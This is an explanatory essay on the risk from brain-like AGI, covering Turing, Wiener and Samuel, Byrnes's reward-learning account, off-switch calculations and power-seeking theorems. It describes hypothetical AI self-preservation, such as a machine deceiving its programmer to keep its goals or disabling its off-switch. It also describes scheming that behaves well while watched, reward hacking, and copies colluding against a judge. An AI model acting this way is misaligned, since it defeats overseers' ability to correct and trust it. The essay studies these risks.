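# Would Brain-Like Machines Threaten Humanity, and Does a Distant Threat Call for Action Now?

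## What is a brain-like machine, and how did the dispute about its danger begin?

A brain-like machine gets its intelligence from the same broad principles as the brain, whatever it is made of. Nobody has yet built one that can do everything a person can. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine would endanger humanity. Those who think it is far off also disagree about whether the distance justifies waiting to address the danger.

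In May 2015, a few months after several famous people had called artificial intelligence (AI) a threat to humanity's survival, the British weekly The Economist published a briefing on AI that covered both halves of this dispute. *Rise of the machines* conceded to the "doom-mongers" that decades of neuroscience have turned up nothing to suggest that the brain is anything other than a machine, made of ordinary atoms and subject to ordinary physics. An artificial brain, or a different-looking machine that does the same sort of thing, is therefore possible in principle. But the briefing said that actually building one was another matter, and that "for now, the best advice is to ignore the threat". It advised readers to check instead that computers were not about to take their jobs.

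Most of the reassurance was based on the AI of 2015. An image classifier could sort photographs very accurately and still have no goals or motives, and researchers could fool it with pictures that look like television static to a person. Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, blamed part of the alarm on confusion about the word "intelligence". The writer added that AI researchers were not trying to build anything that resembled a biological mind. All of this may have been true, but it doesn't address the danger of a machine that does work like a biological mind, which the writer had conceded was possible in principle. Chace made a similar objection in *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence*, arguing that the lack of volition and awareness in today's computers is a poor reason not to worry about superintelligence.

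The same issue of The Economist carried an editorial, *Powerful computers will reshape humanity's future*, that agreed such machines were distant but gave the opposite advice. It was more doubtful about them, saying that machines with superhuman minds and interests of their own were "still a very long way off" and might never be possible. But it argued that societies should plan for them anyway, by keeping AI systems open to scrutiny and fitting them with an off-switch, much as they already subject armies to civilian oversight and markets to regulation.

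### Four things that people call brain-like

Brains work through neurons, cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. One neuron passes its signal to the next at a junction called a synapse, and much of an animal's learning consists of lasting changes at its synapses. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the human brain, handles much of perception, speech and planning. The hypothalamus and the brainstem, which lie deeper, play a large part in hunger, pain and other inborn drives.

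The term "brain-like AGI" comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who first published a series of essays on the subject in 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can work out and carry out long, unfamiliar projects as capable people and groups can. One example, from Byrnes (2026), *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, is writing a business plan, founding the company and growing it over some years to a billion dollars of annual revenue, without any human help. Brain-like AGI is AGI that uses the main algorithms behind human intelligence, meaning the brain's general procedures for learning and deciding, without copying any particular brain.

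Byrnes considers reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial which actions bring the most reward over time, the most important of those ingredients. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* recounts that computer scientists took the idea partly from the study of how animals learn and of the circuits involved. Such a system needs a reward function, a rule that scores what happens to it and so shapes what it comes to want. According to Byrnes, the human reward function scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Programmers would write the reward function for a machine. Byrnes also thinks that the brain's reinforcement learning is "model-based", meaning that the learner builds a picture of how the world works and uses it to plan, whereas a simpler learner would only repeat whatever had brought reward before.

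Byrnes accordingly divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, starts out knowing nothing and learns over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the inborn drives and sends out the reward. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience could offer to AI safety, reports his rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch. Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as opponents of this view, because they think evolution has equipped the cortex with specialised abilities before any learning starts. If they are right, a learning procedure plus a set of drives would not be enough to reproduce human intelligence.

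Thinking about this machine today is like guessing about aeroplanes in 1870. Someone who watched birds then might have concluded that wings were essential and feathers were not, without knowing what engine the first aeroplane would use or when it would fly.

Whole brain emulation, unlike brain-like AGI, is a detailed simulation of one particular brain, close enough to behave as that brain would. A working emulation of a violinist would remember her childhood and know her repertoire. Its builders would need an extremely fine map of her neurons and synapses, but they might succeed without understanding how the brain works. The builders of a brain-like AGI would need that understanding, though not a map of anyone's brain.

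Neuromorphic hardware consists of computer chips whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses. Such a chip can run an unintelligent program, and Byrnes expects that a brain-like AGI could run on ordinary chips. Some critics argue that the concept of brain-like AGI is incoherent because intelligence needs a body. Byrnes answers that programmers could supply whatever part of having a body turns out to matter, using a simulated body, a robot or virtual hormones. He also mentions Christopher Nolan, an Irishman with lifelong quadriplegia who became an acclaimed author and poet.

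Ordinary neural networks cause most of the confusion because of their name. Researchers invented them in the 1950s, reasoning that brains had intelligence, whatever it was, and ran on neurons. The simulated neurons have always been crude; *Rise of the machines* calls them a "stick-figure cartoon" of real ones. A modern network arranges them in layers. In one that recognises faces, the lowest layer registers the brightness and colour of single pixels, the next picks out edges and shadows, and higher layers combine these into eyes and lips and finally a face. The network learns the rules for this, without anyone writing them down, by adjusting itself over thousands of pictures that people have labelled "face" or "not face".

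A large language model (LLM), the basis of today's leading AI systems, is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text. Byrnes argues that LLMs and brain-like AGI are very different kinds of algorithm. In his view, an LLM gets its abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human writing, and nothing in biology learns quite like that, so good behaviour in LLMs tells us little about how a brain-like machine would behave. Developers now also train LLMs with a good deal of reinforcement learning, which makes the boundary less clear than he suggests. Still, the distinction explains how someone can consistently be alarmed about brain-like machines but not chatbots, or the reverse.

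### From Turing to 2014

The argument that a computer could be a brain is almost as old as computers. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, set it out in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast in May 1951. He started from a property he called universality, which means that a digital computer can imitate any machine of a very wide class if someone programs it to calculate what that machine would do. He concluded that if a brain is a machine of this class, a suitably programmed computer will behave like one.

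Turing acknowledged his assumptions. The brain's behaviour had to be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, and the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics ruled this out. The computer also needed enough storage, which probably meant a machine at least a hundred times as large as the one then running in Manchester. Above all, nobody knew what program to write. Turing compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island, short of paper and not knowing what to write.

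Turing then said that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept control by cutting the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He observed that people do not worry about being superseded by pigs or rats, since that would take millions of years. The danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a proper cause for anxiety. Most people in the present dispute have a much shorter period in mind.

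Nine years later, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discussed a working example, a program that played checkers (draughts) on an IBM computer. Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Simple game-playing programs rated each possible move by fixed weights for such things as pieces gained and freedom to move. This one also used the record of past games to work out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines are not completely under their makers' control.

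Wiener worried about machines that act quickly and obey literally, even if they are less intelligent than people. He thought the human brain far superior in the higher areas of logic and expected it to keep some advantage for a long time. But a factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped it months ago. A machine that learns war from war games may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener wrote that when people cannot step in quickly enough, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also saw a contradiction, familiar from the history of slavery, in wanting a servant to be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. The Economist's 2015 editorial used a similar thought to reassure its readers, saying that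 few customers would want a car with its own ideas about where to go.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal, Science, that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that only what someone has put into a machine can come out, and that any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Anyone who disagrees, he argued, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

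Samuel was right about his own program, which never pursued anything except winning at checkers, but his reply is weaker as a general argument. Turing had already pointed out that people can give a machine orders without knowing what will follow from them. Samuel also conceded a lot by allowing for subsidiary intentions, because a machine might derive a harmful means from a harmless goal, which is roughly what Wiener feared. Finally, Samuel's argument requires human will to differ in kind from machinery, and the neuroscience that The Economist summarized in 2015 offers no sign of such a difference in the brain. The two men never settled the dispute. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* in 1964 that the danger was definite, although machines would not learn more than people "for a long time, if ever". Samuel later wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*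 of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

Neither Turing nor Wiener made the danger depend on the machine working like a brain. I. J. Good, a statistician and Turing's wartime colleague, gave the brain a role in the machine's design. His 1965 paper described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected that the designers of the first ultraintelligent machine would need to understand the human brain better, and he gave much of the paper to a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning. His optimism depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

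Hugo de Garis, who spent the 1990s trying to evolve artificial brains in electronic circuits, was much less hopeful that such machines would be docile. He called the future machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and predicted that people would fight a catastrophic war this century over whether to build them. He had few followers, but he was an early example of a researcher who worked on brain-like machines and said publicly that he feared them.

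The warnings reached a mass audience in 2014. In an article carried by the NZ Herald, the physicist Stephen Hawking and several co-authors wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was "summoning the demon". The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book that treated advanced AI as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected in Edge's *The Myth Of AI* that those who predicted doom shared a mythology with the enthusiasts, since both assumed that computers would inevitably overtake people.

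### Three separate questions

Samuel thought a brain-like machine would never be dangerous, because it could only carry out its programmer's intentions. Those who think it would be dangerous usually doubt that anyone knows how to achieve alignment, which means giving an AI system the goals its makers or humanity intend. They also cite instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different long-range goals to call for the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Byrnes thinks the wrong reward function would leave the machine callously indifferent to whether people live or die.

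The question of when a brain-like machine could exist is about neuroscience, computing and the reliability of forecasts. The answer has no bearing on whether the machine would be safe.

Turing, the 2015 briefing and the editorial printed beside it all put the machine far off, but Turing recommended anxiety, the briefing indifference and the editorial planning, so distance alone cannot explain the difference. Whether to act now also depends on the discount rate and the lead time. The discount rate is the percentage by which someone reduces the weight of a future harm or benefit for each year it lies ahead, and a high rate makes a distant catastrophe count for very little. The lead time is how long a safeguard takes to develop and put in place. If the machine is forty years away and the safeguard also takes forty years, there is no time to delay work on it.

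## How could a machine that learns like a brain come to act against people?

Steven Byrnes has given the most detailed account of how a brain-like machine could come to act against the people who built it. In his account, the machine learns its goals from a rule that its programmers wrote, the rule captures their intentions imperfectly, and the machine then plans competently to achieve the goals it has learned. He doesn't assume that anyone makes the machine hostile on purpose or that it comes to resent people.

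### How the machine learns what to want

Byrnes (2026) explains in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* that the learning subsystem has billions or trillions of adjustable settings, probably the strengths of synapses. These settings are random early in life and at first produce twitching at best. The cortex then finds patterns in sensory input, and patterns in those patterns, which eventually form the model of the world that the animal uses to plan.

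The steering subsystem is more like a set of specific rules, such as the part of a tax program that attaches a particular form for companies in California. Byrnes's examples include getting goosebumps when cold and, when food runs short, producing hunger and starting to reward the cortex for finding something to eat. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in much the same way, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while the person's rewards high social status. Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.

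The steering subsystem also contains very little knowledge of the world. Concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce are in the cortex, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will store them. Byrnes thinks this is why a mouse has a second, cruder visual system in its brainstem, with a circuit that makes it run when a dark blob expands overhead. The blob is often a bird, and a mouse that had to learn about birds first could be killed before it learned to run. Programmers would face the same problem as the genome. They could write code that rewards a machine, but the machine's concepts of "person" and "harm" would be somewhere inside an enormous unlabeled model.

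Rewards come only now and then, so the machine must also learn to predict them. It does this with a value function, which is its running estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. Computer scientists often train value functions by temporal-difference learning, and Byrnes thinks that the brain does something similar. After each step, the learner calculates a prediction error:

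prediction error = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

A "state" is a situation, and r is the reward the learner has just received. V(present state) is the learner's estimate, before the step, of all the reward still to come. V(next state) is the same kind of estimate for the situation after the step. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

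Suppose a machine values its situation at 4. It takes a step, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a situation that it values at 5. If γ is 0.9, the prediction error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4, or 1.5. The result is better than the machine predicted, so it raises its estimate for the earlier situation by a fraction of 1.5. If the error were negative, it would lower the estimate.

Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever usually comes before it. A robot that gets a reward for plugging itself in will come to value the sight of the socket, then the corridor that leads to the socket, and then a clear path down the corridor.

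The machine plans using these learned values. In *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, revised 2026), one part of the system proposes a thought, such as a possible plan, and the value function rates it. The machine drops thoughts that rate badly, and develops and acts on those that rate well. The reward function scores a plan only after the machine has carried it out. The machine can learn from its mistake in most cases, but the correction would come too late if the plan was to copy itself onto a computer abroad or to rewrite its own reward function.

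None of this would start without some reward. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* uses the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games by building its own model of each game and planning with it. If someone set its reward to always be zero, Byrnes writes, it would produce random outputs forever and would never start fighting for justice. This is because when the reward r is always zero and the discount factor γ is less than 1, the learning rule's estimates can settle only at zero for every state, so no plan looks better than any other. Byrnes is arguing against people who expect a very intelligent machine to work out good goals by reason alone. He thinks intelligence alone doesn't supply goals of any kind, so the programmers have to write some reward function.

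### What should the programmers reward?

Programmers could write code that rewards the machine for almost anything. Byrnes suggests that a company might reward its machine for a growing bank balance or for a better solar cell. Rewarding the machine for doing whatever its supervisor wants would be more attractive, but nobody knows how to put that into code.

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. When people try hard to raise a measure that stands for what they want, the measure goes up, but they may lose what they wanted. In one well-known case, researchers trained a program to score points in a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners, expecting it to race. The score was a fair measure of good racing only when players were trying to race, and the program learned to collect more points by driving in circles and hitting the same targets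 repeatedly, even while its boat was on fire.

Byrnes sees no principled difference between a loophole like this and a brilliant solution. People want AI to find solutions they would not have thought of themselves, and driving in circles was one. How much harm a loophole does depends on how hard the machine searches for it and on what the machine can affect, and the burning boat could only affect a video game. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) says a gap can arise between what developers intend and what a system learns because the developers specify the wrong objective or because the system estimates the right one imperfectly. It argues that limited optimisation contains the risk, and that without a limit the gap eventually leads to loss of control.

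Byrnes thinks a really intelligent machine would know what its programmers intended but would not necessarily adopt that intention. He illustrates this with a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens land, prove that they created humanity, and explain that they had meant people to eat their own children and would now like to correct the error. People would understand the aliens but still fight them off.

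The programmers might therefore reward the machine for adopting their intentions, but they would still have to write that reward in code. A supervisor could press a button whenever the machine did what she meant. The machine might then learn to seek the button press itself, and in the worst case it might torture her until she pressed it.

Researchers' proposals often settle for a reward that code can calculate. In "AI safety via debate", two copies of a system argue opposite sides of a question and the winner gets a point. A program can award that point even when nobody knows the answer to the question, where it could not reward the right answer directly. Proponents hope that the side arguing for the truth will tend to win and that the copies will keep each other in check. Byrnes doubts the second part, because the copies might do better by cooperating to hack the judge.

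Some rewards may be necessary to make the machine intelligent. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need inborn curiosity early on, since a machine that knows nothing has no other reason to explore. Once it had learned that information is useful, it would seek information out anyway, and its programmers could turn the curiosity off. If they left it on too long, they might have a machine that cared more about learning more digits of π than about anyone's life. They may be able to find the safe moment to turn it off only by trial and error, on machines that could already be deceiving them.

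Even a good reward function would leave a second problem, because the machine plans with its learned values, and these can differ from the reward. Byrnes's clearest example is a machine whose programmers penalise it for lying but can only penalise the lies they catch. "Don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" both fit the machine's experience exactly, so it could learn either.

Byrnes thinks the machine will learn the second lesson. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the machine visibly does, and he believes all such rewards lead to machines that scheme against their makers. Almost all published reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind. He puts his hope in rewards that depend partly on what the machine is thinking, but he doesn't have a finished design.

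He calls this a bold claim, and the ambiguity alone doesn't establish it, since an honest machine would fit the record equally well. Continual learning makes it more plausible. A brain-like machine would keep learning throughout its working life. If it ever gained reward by lying, the prediction error would be positive and the machine would value lying a little more, with no matching increase for honesty. So the claim depends on how often a machine that began honest would try lying, and nobody has a brain-like machine on which to measure this.

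### Why it would resist its off-switch

So far, the argument leads only to a machine whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Such a machine might only be a nuisance, like the boat. The danger comes from instrumental convergence, the tendency for many different goals to require the same means.

Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to change its goal. It considers letting her do so, but predicts that a cure would then be less likely, so it rates the thought poorly and drops it. It then considers deceiving her, and rates that thought well because it could keep working on a cure. The machine does not need to fear death or enjoy deceit to reason this way, and it would reason the same way if it wanted to design solar cells.

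A small calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Take a machine that earns 1 unit of whatever it values each day. It gives each later day 0.99 times the weight of the day before, which is the part that γ plays in the learning rule. Each day there is also a 1% chance that someone will switch it off for good, after which it earns nothing. Every further day therefore counts for 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, of the one before it, and the expected total is

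1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

If nobody could switch it off, the total would be 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Disabling the switch would therefore double the total the machine can expect. It would be worth doing even if it took a whole day's work, because the machine would give up 1 unit today and still expect a total of 0.99 × 100, or 99.

The same machine with a daily weight of 0.5 has almost nothing to gain from removing the switch. Its total is 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.99), about 1.98, with the switch and 2 without it, a difference of less than half an hour's earnings. Spending a day removing the switch would cut its total from 1.98 to 1, so it would keep working instead.

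Both machines pursue the same thing and face the same risk, but only the far-sighted one has a serious reason to interfere with the switch. The argument for instrumental convergence therefore depends on far-sighted goals. Byrnes similarly attributes the tendency to preferences about the future, mainly weeks or months ahead or more, which leave time for effort spent on gaining future options to be useful.

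Building only short-sighted machines would mean giving up the work people want AGI to do. With a daily weight of 0.5, a reward thirty days away counts for less than a billionth of the same reward today, so the machine would have no reason to begin a research project or found a company. With a weight of 0.99, the delayed reward still counts for about three-quarters as much as one today. Byrnes expects a careful firm that built machines without long-range goals to lose out to a less careful competitor.

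Byrnes doesn't conclude that every powerful machine would try to seize control. The calculation leaves out any aversion the machine might have to interfering with the switch. If it disliked resisting people enough to count doing so as a loss of 60 units, disabling the switch would bring it 100 − 60 = 40 units, less than the 50 it could expect from leaving the switch alone. People also care about how they act as well as how things turn out, and they have still developed science and a global economy. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could be like this too, and that the most important thing to give it is a wish that people remain informed and able to turn it off. Researchers call such a machine "corrigible".

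Such a wish might not last. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, one commenter argued that a machine that objects to committing murder itself may not object to building a successor without that scruple. A machine that wants more people to be alive, by contrast, would build successors that want the same. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a person of real integrity who had to design a successor would try to pass that integrity on, and would say so if he couldn't. The commenter accepted this but answered that nobody knows how to give a machine such integrity.

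In the exchange, Byrnes suggested being careful about the goals a machine has for people. A machine whose goal is for someone to end up with power might lock her away somewhere safe while it gathers power on her behalf. It can't do that if its goal is for her to keep power the whole time. He offered this as a toy example, not a plan.

Reinforcement learning succeeds today despite Goodhart's law because researchers work by trial and error: they train a system, turn it off if they don't like what it does, change the reward and try again. With the boat, they could add rewards for passing waypoints along the course, or take away the targets. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for some time. It stops working once a machine plans well enough to foresee its programmers' corrections and allow for them, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such a machine would behave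 well while its programmers were watching. They would see better and better demonstrations and larger profits until they could no longer correct it. Whether it could then gain enough power to threaten humanity depends on much besides its motives.

The weak point in this step is the assumption that the machine would turn against people suddenly. A machine that was only moderately good at deception would presumably try it and get caught, which would warn its programmers and give them something to study. Byrnes replies that people seldom launch a coup until they are fairly confident of winning. But some coups do fail, and clumsy machines might also try and fail.

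### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A calculation about one imaginary machine doesn't show that the incentive is general. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that it is. They used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decision-making made up of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. They asked which behaviour would be best across all possible reward functions, meaning all the ways of assigning rewards to the states. They defined a state's power as the reward that a perfect planner could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions. States that leave many options open have more power because whatever a reward function favours is more likely to be within reach.

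The simplest case has four final states. One is "off", where the machine stays permanently if it lets someone switch it off. If it stays on, it can choose among the other three and remain in the one it prefers. If rewards are assigned to the four states at random, each state is equally likely to be the best. A machine that values long-term reward will therefore prefer to stay on under three-quarters of the reward functions. With 99 other states to choose from, it will prefer to stay on under 99% of them.

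The theorems extend this idea to more complicated cases. Suppose the outcomes of one action include a matching copy of all the outcomes of another, plus others. Across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the action with more options is best at least as often as the other. Like the off-switch calculation, the results about shutdown and final states also require a far-sighted planner, with a γ close to 1.

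The proof assumes a planner that sees everything relevant about its situation and always chooses the best action, which no real machine does. Turner and colleagues themselves wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power. In a 2022 sequel, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of perfect planning and found a similar tendency in many other decision procedures, as long as changing the procedures' settings can direct them toward different goals.

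The theorems also count reward functions as if one were picked at random, but programmers choose a reward function for a purpose, and they may choose one of the minority that make shutdown acceptable. And a trained machine pursues the values it has learned, which may differ from its reward. The count also depends on assigning rewards to states of the world. Byrnes similarly argued in the discussion under his essay that any sequence of actions is the best by some measure, so calling a machine a maximiser doesn't help us predict what it will do unless we specify what its goals are about.

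In the simple models the theorems cover, most goals favour keeping options open, even when nobody has built in that preference. The theorems are therefore most useful as an argument against the hope that a machine will be harmless unless somebody deliberately makes it want power. They are much less useful for judging a machine trained specifically to accept correction, because the risk then depends on whether the training works.

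### The dispute over the cortex

Byrnes's account of the brain is disputed. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* divides researchers into two sides, in what he calls a caricature. He says his side includes the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who has said outright that the cortex learns from scratch, and probably Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who have tried to base AI on the cortex. Besides the evolutionary psychologists, the opponents include the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that evolution has already trained the cortex like a neural network.

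Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* is sympathetic to Byrnes and calls his picture of two interacting subsystems a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience. Its writer reached a related view independently. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had built many specific "cost functions", or measures of error for a learner to reduce, and that these train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

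Some of the evidence for learning from scratch comes from comparing animals. Byrnes reports that the telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and other parts he thinks learn from scratch, makes up 87% of the human brain by volume. The figure is 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. These figures fit the idea that flexible intelligence needs a lot of learning machinery, but they don't show that the machinery starts out blank, because a large cortex full of inborn abilities would give the same percentages.

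Newborn animals are a more direct test. Human babies turn towards faces, and Byrnes himself mentions a study in which chicks behaved as if hidden objects still existed, though they had never met another animal or been in a situation where that assumption would have helped them predict anything. These results show that some knowledge is inborn. Byrnes can place it in the steering subsystem, and for faces there is evidence of a mechanism in the brainstem. But if researchers found detailed inborn knowledge in the cortex, his division of the brain would be wrong.

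The danger depends only partly on this dispute. A machine that learns values from rewards and plans ahead will be subject to Goodhart's law and instrumental convergence even if evolution built some knowledge into the human cortex. If the opponents are right, engineers have more to discover before they can build a brain-like machine, so it will probably take them longer. They might also find it harder to give the machine human kindness, if some of that kindness comes from inborn structure in the cortex that a reward function can't reproduce.

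### Why well-behaved chatbots don't reassure Byrnes

Many people who use LLMs every day find this far-fetched. A chatbot asked to fix a memory leak doesn't usually delete the whole program, even though that would remove the leak. Byrnes agreed in June 2025 that LLMs seemed fairly nice on the whole and were probably not faking it. But he thought they were nice because they imitate human writing, which a brain-like machine would not do.

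An LLM's main training turns observations directly into behavior. When the next letter in some text is "a", training adjusts the model to produce "a" in that place. By contrast, a person who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream. She'll join it only if she wants some, or perhaps if she admires the man. People do copy one another a great deal, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to, and that this desire comes from inborn social drives.

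An LLM therefore picks up people's habits along with their skills. Helpful behaviour in human writing usually isn't the first stage of a plot, so helpful behaviour in an LLM that imitates that writing usually isn't either. A brain-like machine would learn from the same text how people behave and what they want, without coming to want those things itself. It could then use that knowledge against people, as hunters and soldiers use what they know about how their targets think.

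Byrnes attributed 99% of an LLM's competence to imitation and supported this with made-up figures for a hard mathematical proof. A network with random settings might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to imitate text might raise this to 0.1%, training on ratings of its answers to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Measured in powers of ten, imitation accounts for about 95% of the improvement in this example, a little less than he claimed. But the last two stages would matter much more to a user than that share suggests, because they turn a system that almost never finds the proof into one that finds it nearly a third of the time.

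This matters because Byrnes thought the later training was less safe. Rating an LLM's answers removes a lot of rude or incoherent behaviour, but raters can't tell whether an answer comes from a system that is really helpful or from one that is helpful only until a better opportunity comes along. Training on checkable problems rewards success however the system achieves it. Byrnes cited reports from heavy users that the newer "reasoning" models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. He expected that as developers relied more on such training, their systems' good behaviour would come less from human writing and would deserve less trust. A brain-like machine would be the extreme case, because its training would involve no imitation at all.

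Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that AGIs trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people to get reward, develop misaligned goals that carry over to new situations, and seek power to pursue those goals, all while appearing aligned. They later revised the paper to include direct evidence published up to early 2025. If they are right, the distinction between LLMs and brain-like machines offers less protection than it appears to, and studying how LLMs go wrong could teach researchers something about both.

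In his reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt challenges the idea of an abrupt shift away from LLMs. He thinks developers could move gradually to systems more like MuZero, probably using LLMs as components, and that weaker versions of any new kind of system would come before the dangerous ones. He accepts that the two kinds may differ a lot when it comes to alignment. But he expects several safety methods to work on both, including training on human ratings, inspecting a network's inner workings, and controls designed to hold even if the system is untrustworthy.

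Another commenter cited a practical success with Claude 3.7, an LLM made by Anthropic that had visibly exploited loopholes in its tasks. Anthropic worked on the problem, and Claude 4 did so much less. Byrnes answered that this was the usual trial and error, which works on faults people can see. He said it wouldn't work on a machine that behaves well until it gets one good chance to betray its makers, because by the time they saw the fault, it would be too late to train it away.

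Several commenters suggested that an LLM could solve the reward problem directly. Programmers would describe good behaviour in ordinary language, and the LLM would judge whether the machine's actions were in the right spirit, which should close the loopholes in code that is applied too literally. One of them added that judging is often easier than doing, and that spammers find it hard to get past a good filter. Byrnes objected that the judge could still penalise only what it detected, so the machine might again learn not to get caught. A spam filter can also be improved after it lets some bad messages through, but there might be no chance to improve the judge after it misjudged a very capable planner.

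Byrnes has the stronger argument about what LLMs can show. If their good behaviour comes from imitating people, it is weak evidence about a machine that doesn't imitate. But he goes much further when he says that anyone who meets a future AGI that seems nice can be almost certain it is scheming, unless someone has invented new ways to align it by then. That claim holds only if nothing carries over from LLMs and the machine's builders keep rewarding only visible behaviour.

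Much therefore depends on how people build the machine. One commenter expected developers to start with an LLM and gradually add reinforcement learning and lasting memory. This would wear away the good behaviour the LLM learned from human writing. It would also give researchers a series of partly brain-like systems on which to test their methods before adding the last piece, a step the commenter still found "pretty scary". If someone instead finds the brain's learning algorithm and uses it to train a machine from scratch, the machine will have no habits learned from human writing, and any good behaviour will have to come entirely from the reward function.

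## Would leaving out human instincts, or copying them, make it safe?

The builders of a brain-like machine would have to decide which human instincts, if any, to give it. Two approaches have distinguished supporters. One is to leave out the drives that make people greedy and violent, and build only the part of the brain that learns. The other is to copy the drives that make people care about one another, perhaps by copying a whole person.

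### A map that doesn't want to go anywhere

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later founded Numenta to study the neocortex, has made the fullest case for leaving the drives out. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In his theory, the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, contains about 150,000 columns. Each column is roughly the shape of a grain of rice and learns its own models. The columns then combine their results, a process Hawkins calls voting, to identify what the person is looking at or touching.

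Hawkins compares the result to a map. A general and a tourist can use the same map, but the map itself has no goals. He says goals come from the old brain, which is roughly Byrnes's steering subsystem. Suppose the old brain signals hunger. The neocortex recalls two places with food, one reached along a river and the other across a field where tigers live, and has no preference between them. The old brain associates tigers with danger and rules out the field. A copied neocortex without an old brain would know both routes but have no motive to take either.

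Jeff Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his confidence came from understanding the mechanism. A computer can run programs that its designers never imagined, but it can't decide to add a new part to its own processor. He thought people who fear intelligent machines imagine something like a person but cleverer. He did fear self-replication, which even viruses can do without intelligence, and he wanted society to regulate it.

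Byrnes agrees with Hawkins about most of this, including the claim that a learned model has no goals of its own. But a machine without goals wouldn't do anything, so nobody would pay much for it. Hawkins accepts this too. He doesn't want to send construction robots to Mars and have them sit idle, so he would give them goals, along with safeguards like the automatic brakes on a car.

The problem starts with those goals. Byrnes imagines that the Mars robots need an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant, and there isn't any. A robot has to think up ways of getting some, and its substitute for the old brain has to pick out the promising ideas. Simple code can't do that, so the robot has to learn the value of ideas from rewards, and what it learns may not match what its builders intended. Byrnes finds an example of such a mismatch in Hawkins's book, where Hawkins encourages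 readers to use the neocortex to thwart the old brain. People can turn against the drives that trained them, so a machine might too.

The comparison with car brakes has a similar weakness. Automatic brakes work partly because the car isn't looking for a way around them. If a machine came to want copies of itself, it would treat a module that blocked it from copying its own software as an obstacle, and its understanding of the world would far exceed anything built into the module. Byrnes would still install such a module, because it could prevent accidents while the machine was young. He wouldn't rely on it later unless the machine also wanted the module to work.

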